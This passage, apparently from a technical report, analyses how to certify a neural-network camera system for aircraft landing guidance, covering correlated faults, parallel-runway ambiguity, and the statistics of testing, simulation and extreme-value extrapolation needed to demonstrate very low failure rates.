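| **10⁻⁴** | **6×10⁻⁸** | **1.9×10⁻⁶** | **1.1×10⁻⁹** |
| 10⁻³ | 6×10⁻⁶ | 1.9×10⁻⁴ | 1.1×10⁻⁶ |

At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁴, the risk from double faults is 30 per cent of the budget with four corners, as calculated earlier, and more than nine times the budget with 20 keypoints. If the monitor tests all 190 pairs, only triple faults remain unmonitored, and these are negligible. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues leave the unmonitored risk out of their derivation because they assume it is small. That is reasonable for four corners and their own budget of 10⁻⁵, of which double faults take up 0.6 per cent.

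The result is sensitive to p because the formula squares it. If the true rate is 10⁻³, the probability of double faults among four corners alone is 30 times the CAT I budget. With 20 keypoints at the same rate, the probability of triple faults would be more than five times the budget, even with a monitor that tests every pair.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose each corner still has a fault probability of 10⁻⁴, but one fault in ten affects both corners at the same end of the runway because the network has followed the wrong painted line. The probability of such a fault is then 10⁻⁵ at each end, or 2×10⁻⁵ in total, which is 100 times the CAT I budget and more than 300 times the value calculated for independent faults. The budget would allow at most one corner fault in 1,000 to affect both corners, even if nothing else used any of it.

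Satellite engineers set the probability of common-cause faults separately from the single-satellite rate. For vertical guidance, *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* recommends a probability of 10⁻⁴ for a common-cause GPS fault, ten times the value for a single satellite, although the researchers knew of no such fault that would have affected dual-frequency users. A camera threat model should likewise have separate entries for faults that affect both corners at one end, all the points along one edge, and all the keypoints together. The monitor would need enough measurements from outside each group to test it.

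### When all the keypoints move together

If the network has selected the wrong runway, extra keypoints on that runway do not help. A fault of the form f = Hδ, where δ is a change of pose, moves the estimate by δ and does not change the residual.

Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 200 m apart. If the network selects the wrong one, all the runway corners still fit, but the position is wrong by five times the horizontal alert limit. A protection level of 3 m would be correct for the runway in the image, but not for the one the crew has to land on.

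The runways can differ in size if they have the same proportions, as do a runway 45 m wide and 2,700 m long and the 50 m by 3,000 m runway in the examples. Seen from 2 km, the smaller runway's corners appear in the same places in the image as the larger runway's corners seen from 2.2 km. The position estimate would then have a range error of 222 m and a height error of 13 m in addition to the sideways error, still with no residual.

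A taxiway is easier to detect if its proportions differ from the runway's. A taxiway 23 m wide and as long as the runway would produce a residual of about 11 at 2 km, well above the alarm threshold. At 5 km, the residual would be only about 3, so the test would usually miss it. But the solver would place the aircraft almost 12 km away, an error that even a rough distance measurement would reveal.

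Satellite navigation has a similar undetectable fault. Operators use predictions of the Earth's orientation to convert satellite orbits into positions relative to the ground. If every satellite used the same wrong prediction, the measured ranges would all be consistent with a horizontally shifted position. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* considers this risk negligible because several organisations calculate the values separately and the true values change slowly, by the equivalent of less than 25 cm a day, so operators can easily notice an error of a metre or more. This argument relies on information from outside the receiver, as a safety argument for a camera must.

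Another sensor can distinguish two runways 200 m apart if its sideways error is less than 100 m. A satellite position or an ILS localizer signal is easily accurate enough. Even an inertial unit could do it for a while after satellite signals are lost, because at a typical drift of one nautical mile per hour its error grows by about 77 m during a 150-second approach. But the comparison must use a position that the camera has not already corrected, since a camera tracking the wrong runway would pull that position toward the same wrong runway. Heading can help rule out a crossing runway, but not a parallel one.

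If both runways are visible, the image may be enough to distinguish them. The network that Klushyn and colleagues describe can locate the keypoints of several runways in one pass, so the software could compare their arrangement with the airport map. If the network detects only one of two identical runways, the ambiguity remains.

Comparing the painted runway number and letter with the published approach data would also identify the runway, but the characters become legible too late. If they are 9 m long, they are only two pixels tall in the image at 2 km and about five at the CAT I decision height. They reach 11 pixels about 500 m from the threshold.

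Until then, a system could use the method in the patent application *Vision-Based Navigation System Incorporating High-Confidence Error Overbounding of Multiple Optical Poses* (2023). It would calculate a position for every plausible match between the image and the map, and discard a position only if there were enough evidence against it, for example from a different type of sensor. A single error bound would then cover all the remaining positions. For the two parallel runways, this bound would be at least 100 m, even if the system reported a position midway between the two candidates. That exceeds the 40 m alert limit, so the camera guidance would remain unavailable until another source ruled out one of the runways.

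## Whether testing can demonstrate one failure in a billion landings

A developer who flies a camera system on many approaches and sees no dangerous error has not shown that the error rate is zero. Suppose the system gives hazardously misleading information on a share p of approaches. If the approaches are independent, the probability of n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. It falls to 5 per cent when pn is 3.0, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p takes

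n ≈ 3/p

approaches without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same rule and give 4.6/p for 99 per cent confidence. The last column below assumes that all of the world's roughly forty million commercial flights a year take part in the test.

| Limit | Failure-free trials, 95% | Failure-free trials, 99% | Time for 95% |
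|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (assumed vision fault rate) | 30,000 | 46,000 | 7 hours |
| 2×10⁻⁷ (CAT I approach) | 15 million | 23 million | 4.5 months |
| 10⁻⁹ (both ILS transmitters, Category III) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 75 years |
| 0.5×10⁻⁹ (one transmitter) | 6 billion | 9.2 billion | 150 years |

A single failure raises the number of approaches needed for 95 per cent confidence from 3.0/p to 4.7/p, which is 24 million for CAT I. Even a network with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 15 million approaches. The higher count is valid only if the developer leaves the network unchanged, which would be hard to defend after a dangerous error. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, hold that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the old data.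 In a conventional program, an engineer may be able to show that a correction affects only one function. Retraining usually changes weights throughout the network, so the developer can't make that argument and must restart the count from zero.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave the rule of thumb that an assessor whose only evidence is a run without failures should expect about an even chance of another such run of the same length. The same answer follows from assuming that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n landings without a failure, the probability of m more is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. The assessor would therefore need to see a billion landings without a failure to have about even odds that the next billion will also be free of failures.

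### What Butler and Finelli ruled out

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the best-known case against using tests to demonstrate such low failure rates. The two NASA engineers considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one. A single failure is also too little data for a good estimate of the rate.

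Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ moderate. The CAT I limit is in the moderate range, at 4.8×10⁻⁶ per hour of approach flying. Testing 15 million approaches would take 625,000 flying hours, which is a very large test but not one lasting many thousands of years. The Category III figure of 0.5×10⁻⁹ per landing equals about 10⁻⁸ per hour if each landing also counts as 150 seconds, so their argument applies to it in full.

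Reliability growth models would still require impractically long testing. Engineers using these models test a program, correct each error they find, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate to estimate that of the final version. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of correction. At ten inputs a second, they required a probability of at most 2.8×10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 errors, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

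The shortcut fails because each remaining error is rarer than the one before. It probably works even less well for a neural network, because retraining may correct the position estimate for one scene and worsen it for another. A computer can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because replaying an approach does not produce a new one (simulated approaches raise separate questions).

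Butler and Finelli also examined redundancy. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3×10⁻¹². But engineers would have to demonstrate that independence, which takes as long as testing the whole system. For example, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they are independent. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

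Experiments have shown that separately written programs do not fail independently, at least where failures were frequent enough to observe. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Coincident failures were far more common than independence predicts. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, in which a majority vote of three versions failed five to nine times less often than one version. If networks behaved similarly, voting would reduce a failure rate of 10⁻³ per approach to between 1×10⁻⁴ and 2×10⁻⁴, whereas independence would give 3×10⁻⁶. Voting may help even less if the networks are trained on the same images. A camera and a satellite receiver more plausibly fail independently, apart from the common causes described earlier.

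### Why a million images are not a million trials

According to Aviation Week's *Airbus Acubed Collects Data To Train Autonomous Flight System*, the Airbus approach to landing by camera involves collecting millions of real-world images. Three million images at ten a second come from only 2,000 approaches. If each approach has m images and any two of them have a correlation of ρ in whether they are wrong, n images are worth about

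n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For rare errors, ρ is roughly the probability that a second image from the same approach is wrong when the first one is. With 1,500 images per approach and a ρ of 0.5, three million images are worth about 4,000. With a ρ of 0.01, they are worth about 190,000.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an aviation example of how much depends on whether errors in successive images are independent. A network looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the safety assessment allows it to miss a sign on 2×10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of twelve successive images. If the errors were independent, the network could miss the sign in 12.4 per cent of images and still meet the target. If the network instead detected the sign in either all twelve images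 or none, the same error rate would make it miss the sign on 12.4 per cent of operations, 620 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, and assumes independence only to set the requirements, not to verify them. But with correlated images, a network could meet the per-image requirement and still miss the target by a wide margin, so the developer also has to test complete operations. Pai also calculates that checking the per-image rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent samples, which consecutive video frames would not provide.

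Complete approaches can be correlated too. Suppose a test programme records 15 million approaches to 300 runways in four seasons, or 12,500 for each of the 1,200 combinations of runway and season. Suppose also that after one dangerous approach, every other approach to that runway in that season has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, perhaps because of low sun at a certain hour. By the same formula, the 15 million approaches are equivalent to about 119,000 independent ones and support a limit of 2.5×10⁻⁵, about 126 times the CAT I figure. Each combination is equivalent to at most 100 independent approaches, because a few hundred flights would probably reveal a problem of that size, and thousands more would add almost no information about other runways.

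Ladkin and Littlewood list further conditions for the zero-failure rule:

- The software must start each trial from the same internal state. A whole approach can count as one trial if the navigation filter restarts beforehand, but not if it keeps an estimate of the camera's alignment from the previous flight.
- The test must detect every failure.
- The mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the test, not merely similar.

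The last condition excludes many useful tests. Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* reports that the project's eighteen approaches included steep glide slopes and sharp rolls. Such manoeuvres help find weaknesses, but they occur far more often in the tests than in service, so the developer can't count approaches that include them as ordinary trials.

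Hidden dependencies can also invalidate the count. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer was sure that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A network tested from spring to autumn could fail in the same way at the first snowfall. Valentin and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from test results alone whether a network has learned a general rule or relies on a coincidence in the data.

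### Combining tests with a prior argument

Assessors usually know more about a system than its test record. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, lets them use that knowledge without assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. Before testing, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with this statement gives the least confidence that the failure rate is within the required limit b.

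When no failures occur, the worst distribution has only two possible rates. The rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise it is just above b. After n independent approaches without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is therefore at least

θ e^(−εn) / (θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−bn))

For the CAT I limit of 2×10⁻⁷ and a goal ten times stricter, this gives:

| Prior confidence in a rate of 2×10⁻⁸ or lower | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence in the CAT I limit |
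|---|---|
| 50% | 16 million |
| 75% | 10 million |
| 90% | 4 million |
| 95% | none |

If the assessor is initially 50 per cent confident in a failure rate of one in 50 million, the method does not shorten the test. Initial confidence of 90 per cent shortens it by almost three quarters, but the assessor then needs very good reasons for that confidence before any test flights. Development records are the obvious source of such reasons, but they contain no failure rate. For a simple reactor protection system, an assessor may be able to argue that the program contains no faults. Salako and Zhao accept that nobody can expect this of self-driving software that relies on machine learning, and the same should hold for a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position for landing.

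They also let the assessor doubt whether the tests are independent, which has a surprisingly strong effect. Suppose the assessor in the third row gives a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation between approaches. In the worst case, confidence peaks at 93 per cent after 11 million approaches, then falls to 87 per cent after 50 million. If approaches were independent, a system with a failure rate of 2×10⁻⁸ would be expected to fail about once in 50 million, so a failure-free record that long begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the failure detection does not work. A few isolated failures can even give more confidence than none, because they rule out the possibility that outcomes never change during the test.

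Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that a given number of future demands will all succeed, rather than a failure rate. With the same 90 per cent prior and 15 million independent approaches without a failure, their formula gives at least a 72 per cent chance that the next 15 million will also be free of failures, compared with about 50 per cent for an assessor who has no prior evidence.

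Researchers have begun to apply such methods to learned components, mostly in cars. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares statistical methods for self-driving safety and favors conservative Bayesian inference for high-reliability claims. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each situation. Its test case is a simulated detector in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. Separate rates fit the ICAO rule that safe approaches may not offset dangerous ones. But if the CAT I limit applied to each of eight situations, the number of failure-free approaches needed would rise from 15 million to 120 million.

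All these calculations assume that future approaches resemble the tested ones. *CUBICS* relaxes this assumption slightly by letting an operator recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of situations changes. It still requires the failure rate within each situation to stay roughly constant, and it gives no estimate for situations missing from its list.

### Shadow operation

Airlines could collect test approaches without extra flights by running the camera system in the background while ILS or satellite navigation guides the aircraft. The system would record its position estimates and protection levels, and the developer would compare them with the reference afterwards. If 1,000 airliners each flew four approaches a day, they would record 15 million approaches in about ten years, but six billion would take more than 4,000 years. The developer would have to leave the network unchanged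 throughout, or store the images and run each new version on them.

The comparison can reveal only errors that the reference can detect. ILS shows deviations from the path, so it can't confirm the camera's estimate of distance to the runway. If the comparison missed one dangerous approach in ten at random, 11 per cent more approaches would make up for it. But more approaches wouldn't reveal an error that affects the reference in the same way, such as a wrong descent angle in a shared database. The developer also has to leave out approaches on which fog hides the runway and the system reports no position, because they can't produce misleading information.

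A camera would help most at airports without ground equipment, but its position estimates are also hardest to check there. Acubed states that Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports, fewer than 1,000 of which have any kind of ILS and fewer than 100 a Category III system. Satellite guidance with SBAS corrections can serve as the reference at many of the others, at least down to the CAT I decision height. Shadow data from large, well-marked runways would be weak evidence of how the camera performs on a short regional runway with worn paint.

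Shadow operation differs from real use even at the same airport, because the aircraft follows the ILS and the camera always sees the runway from close to the correct path. In real use, the camera guides the aircraft, so an error moves it off the path and changes the next image. Shadow data contain few views from off the path, so the developer has to cover those views with other tests.

### Testing only the camera's share

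Most designs do not need the network alone to meet the CAT I limit. For example, if the monitor misses no more than two in 1,000 dangerous faults, a vision fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach is enough, because the product is 2×10⁻⁷. It takes 30,000 independent approaches without a fault to support that fault rate, and the 1,500 test cases mentioned earlier would support the monitor's figure. If each figure has 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that both hold is at least 90 per cent.

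The earlier calculation used the satellite engineers' estimate to get 9,400 approaches for a slightly higher fault rate, 1.6×10⁻⁴. That many approaches would give only 78 per cent confidence. Reaching 95 per cent at that rate would take almost 19,000 approaches.

Correlation raises these counts, but careful planning can limit the increase. With the same 1 per cent correlation as before, the developer could get the equivalent of 30,000 independent approaches in several ways:

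| Approaches per runway and season | Combinations of runway and season | Total approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,270 | 32,700 |
| 100 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 330,000 |

The 1,000 airliners in the earlier example would fly 60,000 approaches in 15 days, but the test would have to run longer to cover every season. A year of shadow operation at a few hundred runways could be enough. After retraining, the developer could run the new network on the stored images, as long as nobody had used them to train it or to choose between versions.

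*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats car perception in a similar way. It counts very large errors as failures and reports an uncertainty with the estimated failure rate, because reliable components seldom fail in the available data.

This approach assumes that the fault rate will be the same at future airports and in future seasons, and that the monitor will work as well against future faults as against the tested ones. The monitor must also be able to detect the fault. If the network selects an identical parallel runway, the error leaves no residual, so either another sensor must supply the missing factor or the developer needs millions of approaches again.

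### How ILS and satellite navigation avoided the count

ILS qualification relies on the design analysis described earlier instead of a count of six billion landings. The analysis works because the transmitter and the monitor each fail often enough for engineers to measure their separate failure rates.

Satellite navigation combines measured rates with monitoring too. The record of five GPS faults in 11 years covers about 2.9 million satellite-hours, enough to support a fault rate near 10⁻⁵ per hour but far too few to support one near 10⁻⁹. Receivers and ground monitors provide the rest of the risk reduction. Thys and colleagues describe a similar division for equipment on the aircraft, where manufacturers usually demonstrate continuity from the mean time between failures and may support integrity with design assurance and fault detection.

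A camera developer can copy this method, but does not yet have the data. Thys and colleagues note that engineers lack operating experience and statistical models for vision errors, so they have to make conservative assumptions. Developers could start with an assumed fault rate, as the designers of the first RAIM receivers did, but this is much safer if the camera only cross-checks another source. Each flight with the camera in that role would also add to the record required for a more demanding use.

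## Whether simulation and extreme-value statistics can replace tests

Aviation authorities already accept simulated landings as evidence when approving automatic landing systems. The manufacturer simulates many landings and checks the simulation against a flight-test programme, typically of 100 landings. The developer of a camera-based position estimator could try to do the same, or extrapolate to rarer, larger errors from the largest ones seen in a moderate number of real approaches.

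### The precedent of automatic landing

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits how often a landing may go wrong. It gives one set of probabilities for when wind, weight, signal errors and other variables all vary as they do in service, and another for when one of them stays at its worst value.

| Event | All variables vary | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown before a point 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
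| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past the threshold | not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) provides the error models. For ILS, the localizer course is offset from the centre line by a random amount, with a standard deviation at the runway threshold of 3.5 m for Category I and 1.5 m for Categories II and III. Random noise, smoothed over about half a second, is added to this offset. A fault is modelled as a ramp error that grows steadily to the monitor's threshold and continues until the time-to-alert has passed. The manufacturer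 has to find the start time and growth rate that push the aircraft farthest off course. One of the wind models uses data from about 2,000 landings by UK airlines.

These simulations show where the wheels touch down when the guidance has a given error, but not how often the guidance is false. For a Level 3 or 4 ILS, the manufacturer may assume that the ground equipment meets its required probability of false guidance, 0.5×10⁻⁹ per landing. EASA warns that a demonstration with one navigation aid may not be valid for another.

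An equivalent model for a camera would need at least:

- the distribution of corner errors for each distance, type of runway and lighting condition, including the correlation between corners;
- the share of the error that stays constant throughout an approach, and how quickly the rest changes;
- the processing delay and the frequency of missing outputs;
- a list of faults, each with a size, a growth rate and the time a monitor needs to detect it.

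Simulating the errors as ramps would not be enough, because a network can jump from the correct marking to the wrong one between two images. Camera errors also depend on the aircraft's position, so the simulation would have to update them as the aircraft moves. More importantly, ground monitors keep ILS errors within the model's tolerances, but nothing does this for a network's errors. Without an agreed model, the developer has to render images and run the network on them.

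### The cost of plain simulation

If a failure has probability p, the estimate from n independent runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). A precision of 10 per cent therefore takes

n ≈ 100/p

runs, or 500 million for the CAT I limit of 2×10⁻⁷. One computer simulating 150-second approaches in real time would need about 2,400 years.

Simulations of simpler systems run much faster. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues simulated a simple lunar lander two billion times, without camera images, and found a failure probability of 5.6×10⁻⁷. This took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, or about 0.02 seconds per landing.

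### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards:

1. Specify p(x), the probability density of the operating conditions x in service.
2. Choose a second density q(x), the proposal, that produces dangerous conditions more often.
3. Draw n conditions from q and simulate each one.
4. Give every failure the weight p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by n.

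Suppose the network fails whenever the aircraft is more than 5.07 standard deviations above its usual path. If the height is Gaussian, this has a probability of 2×10⁻⁷. If the developer centres the simulated distribution at 5.07 and keeps its width the same, half the runs fail, with an average weight of 4×10⁻⁷, so the estimate is again 2×10⁻⁷. About 580 runs give a precision of 10 per cent, compared with 500 million for plain simulation.

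Suppose the network also fails when the aircraft is more than 4.5 standard deviations below the path, where the runway looks flatter. This raises the true failure probability by 3.4×10⁻⁶, to 3.6×10⁻⁶. The shifted distribution almost never produces such low approaches, so the developer still estimates 2×10⁻⁷, which is 18 times too low, with a calculated precision of 10 per cent. Drawing every tenth run from the original distribution would help, but the developer would need about three million runs on average to sample the second region once.

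One of the test systems in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) was a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright and that can fall to either side. The cross-entropy method, an established technique that repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards failures, sampled falls to only one side and underestimated the failure probability by about half.

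Their own method trains a small network to choose the disturbance at each moment from the current state of the system. They tested it on the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. These systems had failure probabilities between 2×10⁻⁵ and 7×10⁻⁵. With 50,000 runs per trial, the average error over ten trials was at most 6 per cent on every system, though individual estimates were typically off by 6 to 18 per cent.

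The researchers could check these results because ten million plain simulation runs were enough to measure the true probabilities. At a failure probability of 2×10⁻⁷ per run, the same number of runs would produce only about two failures. None of the four systems included a perception network, and the collision avoidance test assumed perfect perception.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure. In the example, the score is the height above the path:

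1. Simulate 500 ordinary approaches and keep the 50 with the highest scores. They lie above about 1.28 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.1.
2. Make small random changes to the conditions of these 50, accepting only changes that stay above 1.28 and favouring likely conditions, until there are 500 runs again.
3. Keep the top 50 of these, which lie above about 2.33, and repeat. The next levels are near 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.
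4. At the last level, about 20 per cent of the runs exceed 5.07, so the failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.2 = 2×10⁻⁷.

This takes about 3,200 runs. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, applied the method to a light aircraft, using 500 runs per level and wind distributions from EASA's specifications. They estimated that the aircraft would touch down with its nose more than 2.5 degrees off the runway direction once in a million landings, against a limit of 5 degrees. The relative standard error at 10⁻⁶ was about 35 per cent. Plain simulation would need about eight million runs to match that. The result does not cover mean winds above 5 knots, where they cut off the wind distribution.

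Subset simulation can also miss a failure region. In the example, it never reaches the low approaches because they have the worst possible scores from the first step. Using the position error as the score would fix this only if the error grows gradually. A network that is about to mistake a taxiway for the runway may still have an error of 0.3 m, so the algorithm would discard that run and keep others with ordinary errors of 3 m.

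Delecki and colleagues' diffusion method is meant to find all the failure regions. It trains a generative network on runs that come increasingly close to failure, until the network produces disturbances that cause failures. The method generated failures near 88 per cent of the known failures for the lunar lander and 98 per cent for the F-16 system. A cross-entropy baseline reached 34 per cent on the F-16 and found no failures on the lander. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise reports that the cross-entropy method undersampled some failure regions in a driving scenario and oversampled a rare one.

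These results are encouraging, but calculating the coverage figure requires a sample of true failures. For the lander, that sample came from the two billion plain runs that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The diffusion method finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur.

### A runway detector in a flight simulator

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study to the subject. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Xwing tested a neural network that finds the runway and its corners in images from the X-Plane flight simulator. They varied two inputs, the glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and counted a run as a failure if the network missed the runway.

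Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts whether the network will fail at each combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three runs: one where the uncertainty is large, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. After 333 rounds, the researchers calculated the failure probability from the fitted model, weighting each combination by how likely it is in service.

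The network failed in 571 of the 999 runs, and its estimated failure probability in service was 5.8×10⁻³. Plain simulation would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. In a separate test problem with two failure regions, the method's error was 4 per cent after 90 runs. Without the runs that explore uncertain areas, the error rose to 25 per cent, and with boundary runs alone it was 94 per cent.

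The list of likely failures is probably more useful to a developer than the estimated probability. The estimate applies to single images, and failing to detect the runway affects availability more than integrity. About 17,000 plain simulation runs could have checked the estimate to within 10 per cent, but Moss and colleagues made such comparisons only on other problems. They emphasise that the result depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. For example, they gave the glide slope angle a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If failures began at 4.5 degrees, increasing the standard deviation to 0.6 would make them more than four times as likely.

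The two inputs also leave out weather, time of day and differences between airports. The researchers suggest adding them, but each new input makes it harder to cover all the combinations. Xwing was using the method to supplement the usual software procedures for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft.

Other studies use simulated failures without estimating a probability. Shoouri and colleagues assumed no wind and searched for individual landings that violated their specifications. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) uses pass or fail results from simulated drone landings to retrain the perception network, and this retraining may well improve the network.

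### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Extreme-value methods can use real approaches, so they don't need a scene model. Above a high enough threshold u, the errors of many distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(error > x) ≈ ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of errors above u, σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means the tail is heavy, and a negative ξ means the error has a maximum. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), a weather forecasting study, uses this distribution to estimate extremes beyond the range of its sample.

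Suppose a developer records the largest vertical error on each of 10,000 independent approaches, and 500 of these errors exceed 3 m. The best fit to the 500 has σ = 0.25 m and ξ = 0.1. The usual large-sample formulas then give:

| Probability per approach | Error exceeded with that probability | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.2 m | 4.0 to 4.4 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 m | 4.7 to 5.8 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 m | 5.3 to 8.0 m |
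| 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 m | 5.9 to 11.3 m |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 m | 6.4 to 16.5 m |

The confidence interval widens from 0.4 m to 10 m. The best estimate at 10⁻⁷ is just within the strictest CAT I alert limit of 10 m, but at the upper confidence limit, errors beyond 10 m would occur more than ten times as often as the CAT I integrity risk allows.

Even these intervals assume that the formula holds throughout the tail. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, tested this on a network that calculates the prices of financial options. They fitted the tail to the 270 largest of 100,000 errors and compared it with the results from 100 such test sets. The estimates were accurate for probabilities from 0.25 down to 0.01 per cent, but unreliable below that. An error with a probability of 0.01 per cent occurs about ten times in 100,000 cases, so the estimates became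 unreliable within the range of the observed errors. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) accordingly treats a monitor threshold from such a fit as a fitted operating point, not a certified guarantee.

A rare failure of a different kind is a bigger problem, because the recorded data may not contain it. Suppose that on one approach in 100,000, the network follows the wrong marking and its height estimate is wrong by 25 m. There is a 90 per cent chance that the 10,000 recorded approaches contain no such case. The fit would then be unchanged and would put the probability of an error beyond 10 m at about 8×10⁻⁸, although the true value is at least 10⁻⁵.

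This failure is consistent with extreme-value theory, which requires a sufficiently high threshold. Here the threshold would have to be so high that nearly all the errors above it come from wrong markings, and the developer has no data in that range. The 500 errors above 3 m measure how far the network misses the right corner, so they can't be used to estimate how often it chooses the wrong one.

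### Rendered runways and real ones

A developer can estimate the gap between rendered and real images by training a network on one kind and testing it on the other. Bougacha and colleagues applied the same method to five sources of synthetic images. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four, which suggests that it had learned features peculiar to that simulator. Detectors trained on either of two similar satellite map services worked reasonably well on the other. Because the study compared only synthetic sources, it does not measure the gap between rendered and real images. That gap caused many silent failures in the spacecraft study described earlier.

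Paired flights measure the gap more directly. The developer records a real approach, renders the same views and compares the network's errors in each pair of images. Moss and colleagues suggest a version in which a test crew flies some of the simulated cases that are safe to fly. The rendered geometry has to match the real geometry very closely. Bougacha and colleagues found that the position of the same runway corner can differ by a few metres between image sources. With the camera from the earlier examples, a sideways shift of 1 m at 2 km moves a corner by 3.7 pixels, which could easily hide the difference the developer wants to measure.

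The scene model also sets a floor on the failure rate that a developer can claim. Let m be the share of real approaches with a feature that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as an unusual reflection on a wet runway. The real failure rate is then

(1 − m) × (rate in simulation) + m × (rate on the approaches it leaves out)

More simulation makes only the first term more precise. If 100 paired flights revealed no unmodelled feature, m could still be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the network failed on one in 100 approaches with such a feature, the second term would then be 3×10⁻⁴, or 1,500 times the CAT I limit, even if the network never failed in simulation. Reducing this term to the limit of 2×10⁻⁷ would take about 150,000 paired flights.

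Errors in the assumed frequency of conditions have a similar effect. In the importance sampling example, 580 runs gave a statistical precision of 10 per cent. But if the real heights had a standard deviation 10 per cent larger than assumed, the true failure probability would be 2×10⁻⁶, ten times the estimate.

A hundred landings are more convincing evidence for an autopilot than for a neural network because known equations describe how an aircraft moves, and every landing tests those equations through continuous measurements such as sink rate and touchdown point. The same equations apply in strong and moderate crosswinds, but no comparable equations relate a network's errors in snow to its errors on dry asphalt.

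A camera developer can still use simulation the way it is used for automatic landing, by taking the fault rate from flight data and simulating what happens after a fault. Injected faults would test the monitor and show how far the aircraft leaves its path when the monitor misses one. The result would still depend on how realistic the faults are, but the simulator would no longer have to predict how often they occur.

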